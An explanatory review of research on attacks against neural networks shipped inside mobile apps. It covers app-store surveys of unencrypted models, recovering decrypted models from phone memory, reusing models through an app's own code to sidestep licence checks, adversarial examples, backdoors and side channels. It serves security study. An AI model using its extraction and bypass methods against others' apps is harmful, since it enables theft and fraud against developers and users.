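# Attacks on deep learning models inside mobile apps: model theft, backdoors and robustness tests

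## How a model gets into an app and what an attacker can do with it

Attacks on deep learning models inside mobile apps copy, alter or mislead a trained neural network that an app stores and runs on the user's phone, known as an on-device model. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of several labels, through layers of arithmetic. The numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on many examples. Instead of using an on-device model, an app can upload the photograph to a server that runs the network and returns the answer.

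When the model runs on the phone, the app works without a connection and responds quickly, the user's photographs stay private, and the developer pays for fewer servers. Many developers use LiteRT, Google's framework and file format for running models on phones. LiteRT was formerly called TensorFlow Lite, or TFLite, and most of the research still uses that name. Google says on the framework's front page, *Build once, run everywhere*, that more than 250,000 apps use LiteRT.

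Everyone who installs an app with a built-in model receives the model too. According to Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, the owner of a leaked model loses what it invested in data, staff and computing, and may lose customers to a competitor who uses the copy. A copy also makes it easier to find inputs that the model gets wrong. If the model controls access, as in fingerprint recognition, such an input can let a stranger in.

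### From the training server to the phone

In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) examined an Android app that classifies skin lesions. The user photographs a patch of skin, and the app scores it for melanoma, nevus (an ordinary mole) and other conditions. It then either reports healthy skin or recommends seeing a dermatologist.

Developers train the model on a server, because training takes more data and computing power than a phone can offer. According to *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), they usually train it in advance and ship it in the app's installation package. On the phone, the app only performs inference, which means it computes predictions with weights that no longer change.

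Developers train models in general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, then convert them before shipping them in an app. Google supplies converters that turn a model from any of these three frameworks into a compact .tflite file. During conversion, the developer can also lower the precision of the model's numbers, which is called quantization. Qualcomm's *Export a TensorFlow model to LiteRT* lists 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers as options. An 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the space of a 32-bit one. Quantization also makes the file harder for an attacker to turn back into a trainable model.

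The finished file stores the layers in order, with each layer's dimensions, data type and weights. It can also keep the layers' original names. For example, the entry that Huang and Chen print for one layer begins with "MobilenetV1", the name of a public network.

The model outputs a row of numbers, so it must ship with a label file that links each number to a name such as "melanoma". Developers can put the label file beside the model in the app package, or they can follow Google's *Adding metadata to LiteRT models* and pack it into the .tflite file itself, which ordinary zip tools can then open.

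The app's own code also includes the preprocessing steps. A phone camera produces large pictures with colour values from 0 to 255, but the example classifier in Google's current guide, a MobileNetV2, takes images of exactly 224 by 224 pixels. MobileNet models also need normalized values, so the code subtracts 127.5 from each colour value and divides the result by 127.5 to get a range from −1 to 1. Anyone who copies the weights but skips this step gives the model numbers unlike those it was trained on.

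In its guide, Google tells Android developers to put the .tflite file in the app's assets folder. This folder becomes part of the APK, the archive that Android installs, which free tools can unpack. Sun and colleagues note that an app may instead download its model after installation to keep the package small. They also note that some developers encrypt the file or compile it into the app's code, which makes theft harder but not impossible. In every case, the phone ends up with everything it needs to run the classifier.

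The app doesn't include the training pictures or the software support for computing gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. An attacker can use the label file to partly make up for the missing pictures. Huang and Chen took the label "melanoma" from the skin app's package and then collected public images of melanoma through Google's dataset search engine.

App models were small at first. In 2018, the median model that Xu and colleagues measured used 2.47 MB of memory, compared with about 200 MB for ResNet-50, a standard server network at the time. LiteRT now also runs language models such as Google's Gemma family, but most of the attack experiments have used image classifiers.

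### Why app models descend from public ones

Few app developers train a network from scratch. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) cites the cost of doing so and the shortage of labelled data for most specialised tasks. ImageNet, the collection used to train the best-known public image classifiers, has 1.3 million pictures, while a flower collection that Huang and Chen used to stand in for a typical app task has 6,149 training pictures of 102 kinds of flower. So developers adapt a pre-trained model, a network that someone else has trained and released.

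The public network has N layers, numbered from the one nearest the picture to the one that produces the scores. Layer N is no use for skin lesions because its outputs stand for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the developer copies layers 1 to N−1, including their weights, and adds a new final layer with one output for each new label. The developer then freezes the first F layers, which keeps their weights unchanged, and trains the remaining N−F layers on the new pictures.

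If F = N−1, training changes only the new final layer. In this method, called feature extraction, the copied layers extract general features such as textures and shapes, and the new layer learns which features go with which label. It suits a small data set and a task close to the original one. If F is smaller than N−1, training also changes some of the copied layers. This is called fine-tuning, and it often gives better results when the new task differs from the original one and the developer has plenty of data. The papers call the product of either method a "fine-tuned model".

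The value of F varies widely among real apps. Huang and Chen describe three that started from MobileNetV1. The developers of a traffic-sign app used feature extraction. The developers of an app that reads banknotes aloud to people with impaired sight retrained the top 28 layers of the public network along with the new classifier. The skin app's developers froze no layers, so F was 0.

An app model built by feature extraction is almost entirely a copy of a public model. TensorFlow's official tutorial adapts a MobileNetV2, which has 156 layers by Huang and Chen's count, and freezes the 154 layers before the classification head. An attacker who recognises the public model can download those same layers in a format that still allows gradients to be computed. Fine-tuning moves the app's weights away from the public ones, and much of the research on attacking these models concerns how much protection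 that gives.

### Adversarial examples and the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a method that needs only one step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

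Here x is the original picture as a list of numbers, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and J is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets further from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each number in the picture increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to change them so that the loss falls, while FGSM keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture so that the loss rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every number in the picture goes up or down by the same small amount ε.

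Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. They set ε to 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The network's classification changed, though the picture looked the same to a person.

They explain that so small a change is enough because networks behave much like linear functions. Suppose one unit computes the weighted sum w·x. Adding ε·sign(w) to x raises every term, so the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight had size 0.01, an ε of 0.007 would raise the sum by about 10.5, although no input would change by more than 0.007. Random noise of the same strength changes the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel out.

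In tests on handwritten digits with a larger ε of 0.25, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a deeper network 89.4%. Later methods mostly repeat small steps of the same kind and recompute the gradient after each.

FGSM needs a gradient, and computing it means working backwards through the model from the loss to the picture. The TFLite software only runs the model forwards to produce predictions, so a .tflite file is inference-only and FGSM cannot run on it directly.

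An attacker who cannot get gradients from the victim model can compute an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model that the attacker controls and can get gradients from, and then try it on the victim. This can work because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, models with different structures, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. If the example also fools the victim, the attack is said to transfer. Transfer depends heavily on how similar the two models are, so a public model from which the victim was derived is a promising surrogate.

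### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Security researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's structure. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two.

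Huang and Chen classify the TFLite file as a grey box. An attacker can read its structure and every weight, which a black box would hide. But Google had dropped its official tool for converting such files back into trainable models, so the attacker could not compute gradients on them. They considered writing conversion rules by hand but judged that these would soon go out of date, partly because developers add their own operations.

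Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) overturned that judgement in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*. They first tried existing conversion tools on 244 TFLite models from Android apps and succeeded with 16. They then worked out why the others failed, wrote automatic repairs, and converted 92.6% of the 244 into versions that supply gradients. The label "grey-box" was therefore fair given the tools available in 2022, but it did not reflect any lasting protection in the file.

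The mobile papers also use "white-box" more loosely than NIST does, to mean access to a model's structure, weights and gradients. Under NIST's definition, an attack with that access but without the training data is grey-box.

### Theft, backdoors and robustness tests

Model theft requires less of the attacker than the other attacks do. The attacker installs the app on their own phone and extracts the model from the app package or, if the developer has encrypted it, from the phone's memory. The theft directly harms the model's owner, and the attacker can then use the copy to develop other attacks.

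A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model produce the attacker's chosen output when a trigger, such as a particular mark, appears in the input. According to NIST, the attacker normally has to control some of the training data to plant the association, and later the input to present the trigger. The model in an app has already been trained, so the attacker has to alter the model file instead. The attacker then has to repackage the app, rebuilding it with the altered model, and persuade people to install that copy. The attack harms users, who rely on a model that performs normally whenever the trigger is absent.

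A robustness test measures how easily a model goes wrong. The tester needs a copy of the model, pictures that it classifies correctly, and gradients from the model itself or from a surrogate. Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test pictures for which altering the picture changes the output as intended. Huang and Chen used 50 pictures for each class they tested. The test harms nobody because it runs on the tester's own equipment. It becomes an attack if someone gets the altered pictures into another person's app. In the skin app, this could cause a melanoma to be reported as healthy skin.

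### Three kinds of adversary

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey from July 2026 whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", sort attackers by the point at which they intervene. (Yujin Huang is the first author of this survey and of the 2021 and 2022 studies.)

An input-level adversary controls the data that reaches the model but doesn't change the model file. The survey's example of a purely input-level attack is by Sang and colleagues, who inserted code into apps' preprocessing so that the model received wrongly resized, rotated or recoloured pictures. This example fits the category only loosely, because an attacker who can repackage the app to insert that code controls more than the input.

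A model-level adversary can read or alter the model file. The TYPHON method, for example, changes selected weights, without any training, so that the model performs worse or acquires a backdoor. Copying an unencrypted model file is also a model-level attack.

An execution-level adversary observes or interferes with the app while the model runs. An app has to decrypt an encrypted model before using it, so Sun and colleagues copied the decrypted model from memory.

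Many attacks combine these positions. In the survey's opening scenario, the attacker extracts the model from a traffic-sign app, adds a backdoor, reassembles the app and then places triggers on real signs. This requires control of both the file and the input. Huang and colleagues consider access to the file more realistic, since attackers can work on their own phones, whereas users normally decide what their cameras point at.

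## Surveys of app stores: how many models can be copied

A model is easiest to copy when the developer has left it unencrypted in the app package. Four research groups have measured how common this is by unpacking large numbers of Android apps and searching them for models. Their figures for unprotected models vary from 34% to more than 99%, mostly because the groups counted different things.

### The first count, in 2018

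Xu and colleagues downloaded the 500 most popular free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, 16,500 in all. They did this in June 2018 and again in September. Most developers build on a standard framework, so the researchers wrote a tool that searches an app's compiled libraries for text specific to each framework. An app that contains "TF_AllocateTensor", for example, uses TensorFlow. They then checked the results by hand.

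The number of apps found to use deep learning rose from 166 in June to 211 in September. The 211 apps made up 1.3% of the apps surveyed but 11.9% of all downloads.

The tool could extract models from only 71 of the 211 apps, for a total of 176 models. In the other 140 apps, the developer may have hidden the model, or the app may have downloaded it later. Xu and colleagues could determine how well 120 models were protected. Developers had obfuscated 47 of them by stripping out readable text such as layer names, and had also encrypted 23 of those 47. The other 73 models, or 61%, had no protection.

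Obfuscation hides how a model works but doesn't stop anyone from copying the file. If obfuscated models count as copyable, 97 of the 120 models (81%) were open to copying. But all 120 came from apps in which the tool found a model, so the sample leaves out developers who hid their models well. Either percentage therefore probably overstates the exposure of the 211 apps as a whole.

### A larger survey with Chinese stores

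Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, and found 1,468 that came with machine-learning models. In 602 of these, or 41%, the models were unencrypted. The slides that Sun and colleagues presented break the total down by store:

| Store | Apps collected | Apps with on-device models | Apps that encrypt models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 47 (26%) |
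| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 78 (49%) |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 741 (66%) |
| All three | 46,753 | 1,468 | 866 (59%) |

The 41% figure mainly reflects 360 Mobile Assistant, the source of 77% of the apps with models. On Google Play, 74% of apps with models left them unencrypted.

Sun and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers were more aware of theft or faced a higher risk of it. Protection also depends on the supplier. Many Chinese apps use face-recognition software from SenseTime, which sells ready-made models and has reason to guard them. More than 79% of the apps that used SenseTime's framework had encrypted models, compared with about 20% of those that used TensorFlow or NCNN, a framework from Tencent. The least protected apps used a group of less common frameworks that included TFLite. The 41% figure is therefore probably too low for the TFLite models that most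 attack experiments use.

Exposure was also greater when counted by model than by app, since one app can contain several models. Of 6,522 models, 4,254 were unencrypted. The paper gives this as 77%, but these counts give 65%.

### How ModelXRay finds models and detects encryption

ModelXRay, the tool that produced these numbers, unpacks an app and searches its compiled libraries for words associated with machine learning. Some name a framework, such as "tensorflow", "ncnn" or "sensetime". Others, such as "lstm" and "cnn", are abbreviations for common types of network and help catch frameworks that aren't on the list.

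ModelXRay then looks for the model files, but it can't rely on their names alone. When Sun and colleagues checked 100 machine-learning apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention, and the most common ending for a model file was ".bin", which can contain any kind of data. ModelXRay therefore also accepts a file with any name if its path suggests a model, for instance if it is in a folder called "models". To limit false alarms, it ignores files smaller than 8 KB, files with endings such as ".jpg", and apps without a machine-learning library.

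To judge whether a model is encrypted, ModelXRay calculates the file's entropy, a measure of how evenly its bytes are spread over the 256 possible values. If $p_i$ is the share of bytes that have the value i, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A file's entropy ranges from 0, if it repeats a single byte, to 8, if all 256 byte values are equally common. Good encryption makes data look random, so encrypted files score close to 8. An ordinary model file contains text and numbers in which some bytes occur more often than others, so it scores lower. In the 360 store, unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold for encryption at 7.99.

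Compression removes patterns too, so a compressed file can score almost as high as an encrypted one. ModelXRay rules out compressed files by checking file types and the identifying bytes in compressed formats.

The entropy test can also miss encryption. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 7.99 because that was the average entropy of the encrypted files they had sampled, so some encrypted files will score below it. Small files are especially likely to, because a few thousand random bytes never spread perfectly evenly over the 256 possible values. An encrypted 8 KB model would score about 7.98, and ModelXRay would count it as unprotected. ModelXRay would also miss an encrypted model that a developer had converted into printable text with the common Base64 method, which uses 64 characters and lowers the score to about 6.

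The two surveys also define protection differently. Sun and colleagues count only encryption, while Xu and colleagues also count a model as encrypted if the developer changed its format so that the framework could no longer read it.

Sun and colleagues tested how well ModelXRay could identify which of 438 apps used machine learning. It missed 30 of the 219 that did, all because they used uncommon frameworks, and wrongly flagged none of the other 219. The paper reports a false negative rate of 6.8%, which is 30 divided by all 438 apps. The rate is normally calculated from only the apps that used machine learning, which gives 30 out of 219, or 13.7%.

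The researchers also checked 100 of the apps that ModelXRay had flagged in the survey, and 3 did not use machine learning. If both error rates held for the whole collection, the true number of machine-learning apps would be about 1,650 instead of 1,468. Another 109 apps contained a machine-learning library but no model, so they presumably download one after installation. The survey does not cover how well those models are protected.

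### Recovering decrypted models from memory

Sun and colleagues built a second tool, ModelXtractor, which searches a phone's memory for decrypted copies of encrypted models. They installed an app on their own phone, inserted monitoring code with standard testing software, and used the app until its machine-learning feature started.

By default, the monitoring code copies large blocks of memory just before the app releases them, because by then the app has finished decrypting the model. ModelXtractor searches the copies for signs of a model, such as common layer names. If the format is unknown, it looks for a block the same size as the encrypted file. The researchers then opened the result with public software to confirm it was a valid model.

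The default method was enough for 12 of the 15 models that the paper lists individually. Those apps kept the decrypted model in memory until they finished using it.

Extra layers of encryption did not stop Sun and colleagues from recovering models from two apps. A lending app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive as well. An app that reads printed text encrypted both the model and the code that decrypted it. For the second app, the researchers had to copy a much larger part of the app's memory and search it by hand.

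### What the 66% and the 43% measure

According to the paper's abstract, the researchers extracted models from 66% of the apps that protect them. That percentage is based on the 82 apps they tried, not all 866 that protect their models.

They picked 23 of the 47 protected apps on Google Play at random. From the 819 protected apps in the Chinese stores they selected 59, giving preference to widely shared models and to a variety of app types. They allowed two hours per app. In most of the 82 they never got the machine-learning feature to run, often because an app demanded a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region. The feature ran in 29 apps, and they recovered models from 18 of them. That is 62%, not 66%. (The rows of the paper's own table add up to 19 out of 30, or 63%.)

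The percentage therefore covers only apps whose machine-learning feature the researchers managed to start. They succeeded with 22% of all the apps they tried. The random sample from Google Play gives the fairest estimate for a whole store. Three of the 23 apps turned out to have no encrypted machine-learning model, and the researchers recovered models from 9 of the other 20. With more time or a Chinese bank account, they would probably have succeeded with more apps, so these numbers are best read as minimums.

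The paper also measured how many apps share the models that Sun and colleagues had recovered. They computed a hash of every encrypted model file, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only if two files are identical. The recovered models appeared in the same encrypted form in 347 of the 866 apps with protected models. The paper's headline figure for this is 43%, but the correct percentage is 40%.

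The researchers ran only some of the 347 apps. An attacker could do the same, because recovering a model from one app also gives them the model used by every app that shares it. Only 22% of the encrypted models were unique to one app. The most widespread appeared in 81 apps. It was a SenseTime model for liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a real person and not at a photograph.

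These 347 apps and the 602 that didn't encrypt their models total 949, or 65% of the machine-learning apps in the survey. This figure is a better summary of how many apps had a model that simple methods could copy than either headline percentage.

Later papers have often repeated the figures without their denominators. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on reconstructing models from compiled programs, states that models can still be stolen from 66% of the apps that protect them. *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes running language models in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the phone's ordinary operating system. It cites earlier research as showing that "most" mobile apps leave their models completely unprotected. The survey by Sun and colleagues found this to be true of Google Play, but not of the three stores together.

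### Counts since then

In 2024, Li, Dang and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Luxembourg, published a much larger search, *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*. Their two-month keyword search of 7,259,232 apps from AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps, identified 56,682 that used AI. About 23% of these relied on a cloud service, so they are not relevant to models stored on phones. The yearly figures end in 2021, so the apps are older than the publication date suggests.

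Li and colleagues applied the same entropy threshold of 7.99 to the models they extracted. Only 520 files exceeded it. They report this as 0.25%, which implies a total of about 208,000 files. Sun and colleagues had found 35% of models encrypted.

Some of this gap comes from the choice of stores, since 89% of the apps in the Luxembourg study came from Google Play. But Sun and colleagues had found that even on Google Play, 23% of the distinct models were encrypted. The result also depends on how researchers identify model files. Encrypted files with meaningless names are easy to overlook, and missing them makes encryption seem rarer than it is.

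To check the threshold, Li and colleagues tried to open 50 of the files above it, first in a model viewer and then with the frameworks' own software. None opened, so a high score seems to indicate encryption. They didn't run the same check on files below the threshold, so although the study is good evidence that strong encryption was rare, it doesn't show that the other 99.75% were ready to copy.

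They also compared the hashes of models from 23,466 apps with those of 90 models in a public TFLite library, and found 175 apps that contained an exact copy, usually under a new name. An attacker gains nothing by stealing such a model, because anyone can download the original. The count leaves out adapted models, because retraining even one layer changes the hash. Huang, Hu and Chen had looked for adapted models in their 2021 study by measuring similarity.

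Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, ran both ModelXRay and ModelXtractor on newer apps, drawing on about 210,000 app packages from AndroZoo that dated from 2020 to 2023. Ruimin Sun is an author of both this study and the original one. ModelXRay found about 16,500 models, only about 3,000 of them distinct. Of all the models, 48.81% were unencrypted, or 33.83% when each distinct model is counted once. The success rate of copying rose over the four years.

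Nayan and colleagues call this consistent with the earlier survey, for which they quote a range of 34% to 76%. But that range is the share of *apps* with unprotected models in each store. The comparable figure from Sun and colleagues is 65% of *models*, so exposure appears to have fallen, although the mix of stores also changed.

ModelXtractor did much worse than before. Only 27 different models in the new collection were encrypted and in a format the tool could handle. Nayan and colleagues picked ten at random and recovered none of them in full. Some apps resisted monitoring, and others never started their machine-learning feature or required a local bank account. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory.

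Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that protection had improved, because they would happen about 8% of the time even if the chance of success had still been 22% per app. They do show that the 2020 success rate can't simply be applied to newer apps.

Reviews from 2026 still rely on these studies. The July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues cites Xu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and a study of iOS apps on theft from app packages. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (May 2026) uses the figures of Nayan and colleagues and states that they extracted 16,500 models, although that is the number they found, and only about half of those were unencrypted. The newest apps in any of the four app store surveys date from 2023, so none of the percentages describes what the stores offer now.

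### From exposure to harm

These surveys count models that could be copied and don't record actual thefts. The closest evidence of misuse concerns licences. SenseTime and similar companies supply a licence file with their models, and their software checks it before decrypting anything. Developers usually ship this file unprotected inside the app. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies contained the same licence, and 12 companies shared one of these licences. They consider illegal use likely, though companies with a common owner or contractor could also end up with the same licence.

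Nor is every copied model useful. As Nayan and colleagues point out, an attacker has to work out what the model does, what input it expects and what its outputs mean. Sun and colleagues were more optimistic about the attacker's chances. They judged that more than 81% of the apps they studied contained models that an attacker could use directly, because the models take standard inputs such as images and run on common frameworks. (A later tool, DeMistify, automates much of the remaining work.)

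One developer left the model file in its malware scanner unencrypted but tried to make copies of the model useless by encrypting its input, a list of more than a thousand features of the app being scanned. Sun and colleagues recovered the decrypted list by monitoring the scanner as it ran.

They also estimated that a thief who would otherwise have to develop a model saves $772,040 by stealing one. This assumes that five engineers, each earning $145,000, work on the model for a year, which comes to $725,000. Labelling 750,000 images at 1.2 cents each adds $9,000. The remaining $38,040 covers storing the images and renting one powerful machine around the clock for a year.

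Salaries make up 94% of the total, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed team size and project length. Sun and colleagues call the estimate conservative, but they took the salary from large AI companies and acknowledge that smaller ones may pay less. They also assume that the developer did all the work from scratch. The cost was probably far lower for an app whose developer adapted a public network.

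A thief who would otherwise have bought a licence saves the fee. Face++, another supplier of face-recognition models, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline on any number of devices. Sun and colleagues estimate that a supplier loses $10,000 or more for each customer lost. In their abstract, they mention losses in the millions. At $10,000 each, a supplier would have to lose 100 customers to lose $1 million. They call this part of their analysis subjective because they had no access to companies' actual costs and revenues.

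Sun and colleagues are concerned about security because of what the models do. Of the 1,468 apps, 872 used liveness detection, and more than 100 offered banking or loans. Some lenders' apps film the applicant for a few seconds, compare the face with the photo on an identity card and then set a credit limit. An attacker with a copy of the model could test fakes on it in private until one passed, then apply for a loan in someone else's name. The researchers present this as a possibility and did not attempt it. An attacker would also have to get past the lender's other checks, including any on its servers.

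The researchers reported their findings to 12 companies, including Google, Facebook, Tencent and SenseTime. Five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not realised what a leak could lead to. A third, which already encrypted its models, began discussing better protection. The remaining two knew about the problem but had no practical solution, and one of them was waiting for phone hardware that could keep an encrypted model secure.

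## Extraction experiments: reusing a model in place and inferring it from side effects

The app store surveys counted model files that someone could copy. To use a copied model, a thief must also decrypt it if necessary, prepare each input as the developer did, and know what the outputs mean. The app's own code already does all of this, so in *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) left the models in place and made the apps run them on inputs the researchers chose.

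### Running a model inside its own app

The main example is CIMR DIALCOM, a finance app with more than 100,000 installs that lets users log in with their face. The app reads a licence file, checks that it is valid, and then loads its models through a native library, which is machine code and harder to analyse than the app's Java code. When the user takes a picture, the Java code converts it to a different colour format and passes it to the library, which returns results such as whether the picture contains a face. Someone who had only the model files would have to reproduce these steps without any documentation.

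DeMistify, the researchers' tool, looks for the point where the rest of the app calls the model code. It first identifies the native libraries that run models, using the error messages and other text inside them. It then counts how often the app's Java classes (units of code) call each other. Classes that do one job together tend to call each other often, so the tool groups classes by these counts and picks the group that uses the native library.

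Within that group, DeMistify searches for what Ren and colleagues call boundary functions. Code outside the group calls these functions, but no other function inside the group does. The login app has two: one sets up the face service and the other analyses a picture. The setup function includes the licence check, so an attacker who calls this function doesn't need to defeat the check separately. Likewise, if the app decrypts its model while loading it, the attacker doesn't need to decrypt the model separately.

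Finally, DeMistify traces the app's code to work out the order of the calls and the values each function needs. It installs the app on a test phone and makes the calls while the app runs. Preparing the calls takes about a minute per app.

The attacker gets a working service but no model file. They can't retrain the model or compute gradients on it, and they have to keep the app running. Ren and colleagues suggest that an attacker could run such apps on cloud servers and let others use the models for free, at the owner's expense.

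### Where DeMistify succeeded and failed

The researchers started with 427,471 popular free apps from Google Play, as of September 2021, and found 2,207 that appeared to run models on the phone. One person then inspected, installed and ran these apps, and removed those that crashed, contained garbled code or had no recognisable machine-learning service. Of the remaining 1,511 apps, DeMistify could reuse 1,250, or 82.73%.

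This rate applies only to apps that had already run properly on the test phone. DeMistify succeeded with 57% of the original 2,207 apps, although some of those 2,207 probably had no usable model.

Ren and colleagues counted reuse as successful only if the model returned the same result as the app for the same input. They checked this by hand and treated even small differences as failures. In one video chat app, both results put the face at the same coordinates and gave the same smile probability, 0.007. A document scanner's own result was a single rectangle around the page, but DeMistify got the reused model to return that rectangle with a confidence of 81.5%, plus a second candidate at 18.2%. About 90% of the reusable apps gave detailed numerical output, which helps an attacker build adversarial examples.

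Ren and colleagues examined 50 of the 261 failures, though the counts they give don't add up to 50. Most often, their analysis tools couldn't process an app's code. In seven apps DeMistify supplied the wrong values to a function, and in six it grouped the classes wrongly. Another ten produced no valid output, and five of those used the same supplier's unusual software. Five apps had no model on the phone. Two needed inputs that the researchers couldn't provide, such as a heart recording.

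Encryption does not appear among these reasons, but DeMistify did much worse on apps that used it:

| Form of the model | Apps tested | Apps reused |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted, in a standard format | 401 | 68% |
| Custom format that common frameworks can't open | 1,025 | 92% |
| Encrypted (entropy above 7.99) | 85 | 45% |

DeMistify never has to open the model file, so custom formats didn't stop it. In fact, it succeeded most often on models in these formats, perhaps because many came from commercial software kits that work the same way in every app, so a method that worked in one app also worked in others.

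Renaming classes and functions to make code harder to read didn't help developers either. DeMistify succeeded with 88% of the 821 apps that did this and 76% of the 690 that did not. (The paper's introduction mistakenly describes the 821 as apps with custom formats.)

ModelXRay, the search tool from the 2020 survey, counts a model in a custom format as unencrypted, and 68% of the apps in the table used such formats. A thief could copy these files but not open them with standard software. Ren and colleagues also checked ModelXRay on 304 apps that they had labelled by hand. Of the 152 apps it flagged, 23 (15%) didn't use machine learning, compared with the 3 in 100 that its developers had found. Some were flagged because of accidental matches, such as the name "PatternNode", which contains "rnn", an abbreviation for a type of neural network.

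An attacker who controls the app can query its model without limit. To test how much this helps the attacker, Ren and colleagues chose an app that uses Google software to estimate whether a person is smiling. They ran its model on photographs from a public collection of faces, trained a surrogate on its outputs, and used FGSM to compute adversarial examples on the surrogate. The attack success rate on the app's own model rose from 11% with 3,000 training photographs to 42% with 24,000.

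### Rebuilding a model from compiled code

Instead of shipping a separate model file, some developers use a deep learning compiler, such as TVM, to turn the network into a program that the processor runs directly. This program is easy to copy, but it contains machine instructions instead of a readable list of layers.

In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe REDLC, a 2024 tool by Minghui Li and colleagues that reverse-engineers programs compiled with TVM. It recovers how the network's operations connect, infers each operation's type and settings from the machine code, and produces a model that an attacker can retrain. The survey does not report REDLC's accuracy or the hardware used.

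*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022), by Zhibo Liu, Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues, presented an earlier tool called BTD. It recovers a model's operations, their connections and dimensions, and weights that are identical or nearly identical to the originals. The researchers tested it on programs from eight versions of three compilers: TVM, Glow and NNFusion.

All of those programs were for 64-bit x86 processors, the standard in desktop computers and servers, while phones generally use Arm processors. The researchers consider the core technique mostly independent of the processor, but note that supporting other processors would first require better tools for analysing machine code. According to *NeuroDeX*, earlier tools of this kind also struggled with quantized models and compiler optimisations. Developers routinely quantize models for phones, so BTD's near-perfect results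 on x86 don't directly apply to apps.

### Inferring structure from power use and cache activity

An attacker who can't obtain the model in any form may still learn something about it from a side channel, a measurable by-product of the computation. In *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel* (2024), Liu and Wang recorded the power that known open-source models drew while running, and used these traces to train a predictor to recognise each architecture. They could then apply the predictor to the trace of an unknown model.

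They tested the attack on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for embedded systems. It succeeded in up to 96.7% of cases in a closed-world setting, which usually means that the attacker has profiled every candidate model beforehand. In an open-world setting, where unfamiliar models can also appear, the best result was 87.5%. Liu and Wang describe extracting models "with high fidelity", but according to Huang and colleagues the attack infers the architecture, so an attacker would still need the weights.

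*DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attacking program runs on the same processor as the model. It fills part of the cache with its own data, waits while the model runs, and then times how long the data takes to read back. A slow read means the model displaced the data. Repeating this many times records which parts of the cache the model used, and when.

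Compilers arrange each operation's memory accesses for speed, which leaves recognisable patterns in the record. DeepCache converts an operation's pattern into a short list of numbers, counts the segments in the record, and searches a database of known operations for the closest match. The attacker doesn't need meaningful inputs, because even random noise makes the model run the same operations.

DeepCache was tested on an Intel Core i7-9700K, a desktop processor, against two public image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, each compiled once with TVM and once with Glow. When it monitored the cache shared by all the processor's cores, it identified 95.2% of the operation types and 92.6% of their settings in ResNet18 compiled with TVM, and made no mistakes on the other three programs. When it monitored the smaller cache of a single core, it identified 81% to 95% of the types and 72% to 96% of the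 settings. The networks have only 21 and 23 operations, so one mistake lowers accuracy by about five percentage points.

DeepCache infers the connections between operations from the settings it recovers, but it doesn't recover the values of the weights. The researchers estimate that N operations could form N × 2^(N−1) different networks, or about 22 million for the 21 operations of VGG16. But two operations can connect only if the output of one has the size the other accepts. Applying this rule to the recovered settings left 16 possible networks for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18.

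The DeepCache experiments concern cloud servers shared by several customers, where a stranger's program may well run on the same processor as the victim's. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) rates the leak a serious risk to intellectual property in that setting. But someone stealing an app's model can usually copy the file, or the decrypted model from memory, on their own phone, which gives them both the structure and the weights. If the model is derived from a public network, its structure is already largely known. Side channels would matter more if isolated hardware prevented the thief from copying the model.

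*Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (2024) reviewed attacks that rely on physical measurements and confirmed practical limitations in tests on a current commercial AI accelerator. These results are another reason to be cautious about high success rates in the laboratory.

### Re-testing published attacks on real app models

Nayan and colleagues sorted extraction attacks by where the attacker gets the information, and matched defences to each category:

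| Category | Source of the attacker's information | Typical defence |
|---|---|---|
| App-based | Files in the app package | Encrypting or obfuscating the model file |
| Device-based | The phone's memory while the model runs | Running the model in isolated hardware |
| Communication-based | Data moving between parts of the device, or side channels | Randomising the patterns that leak |
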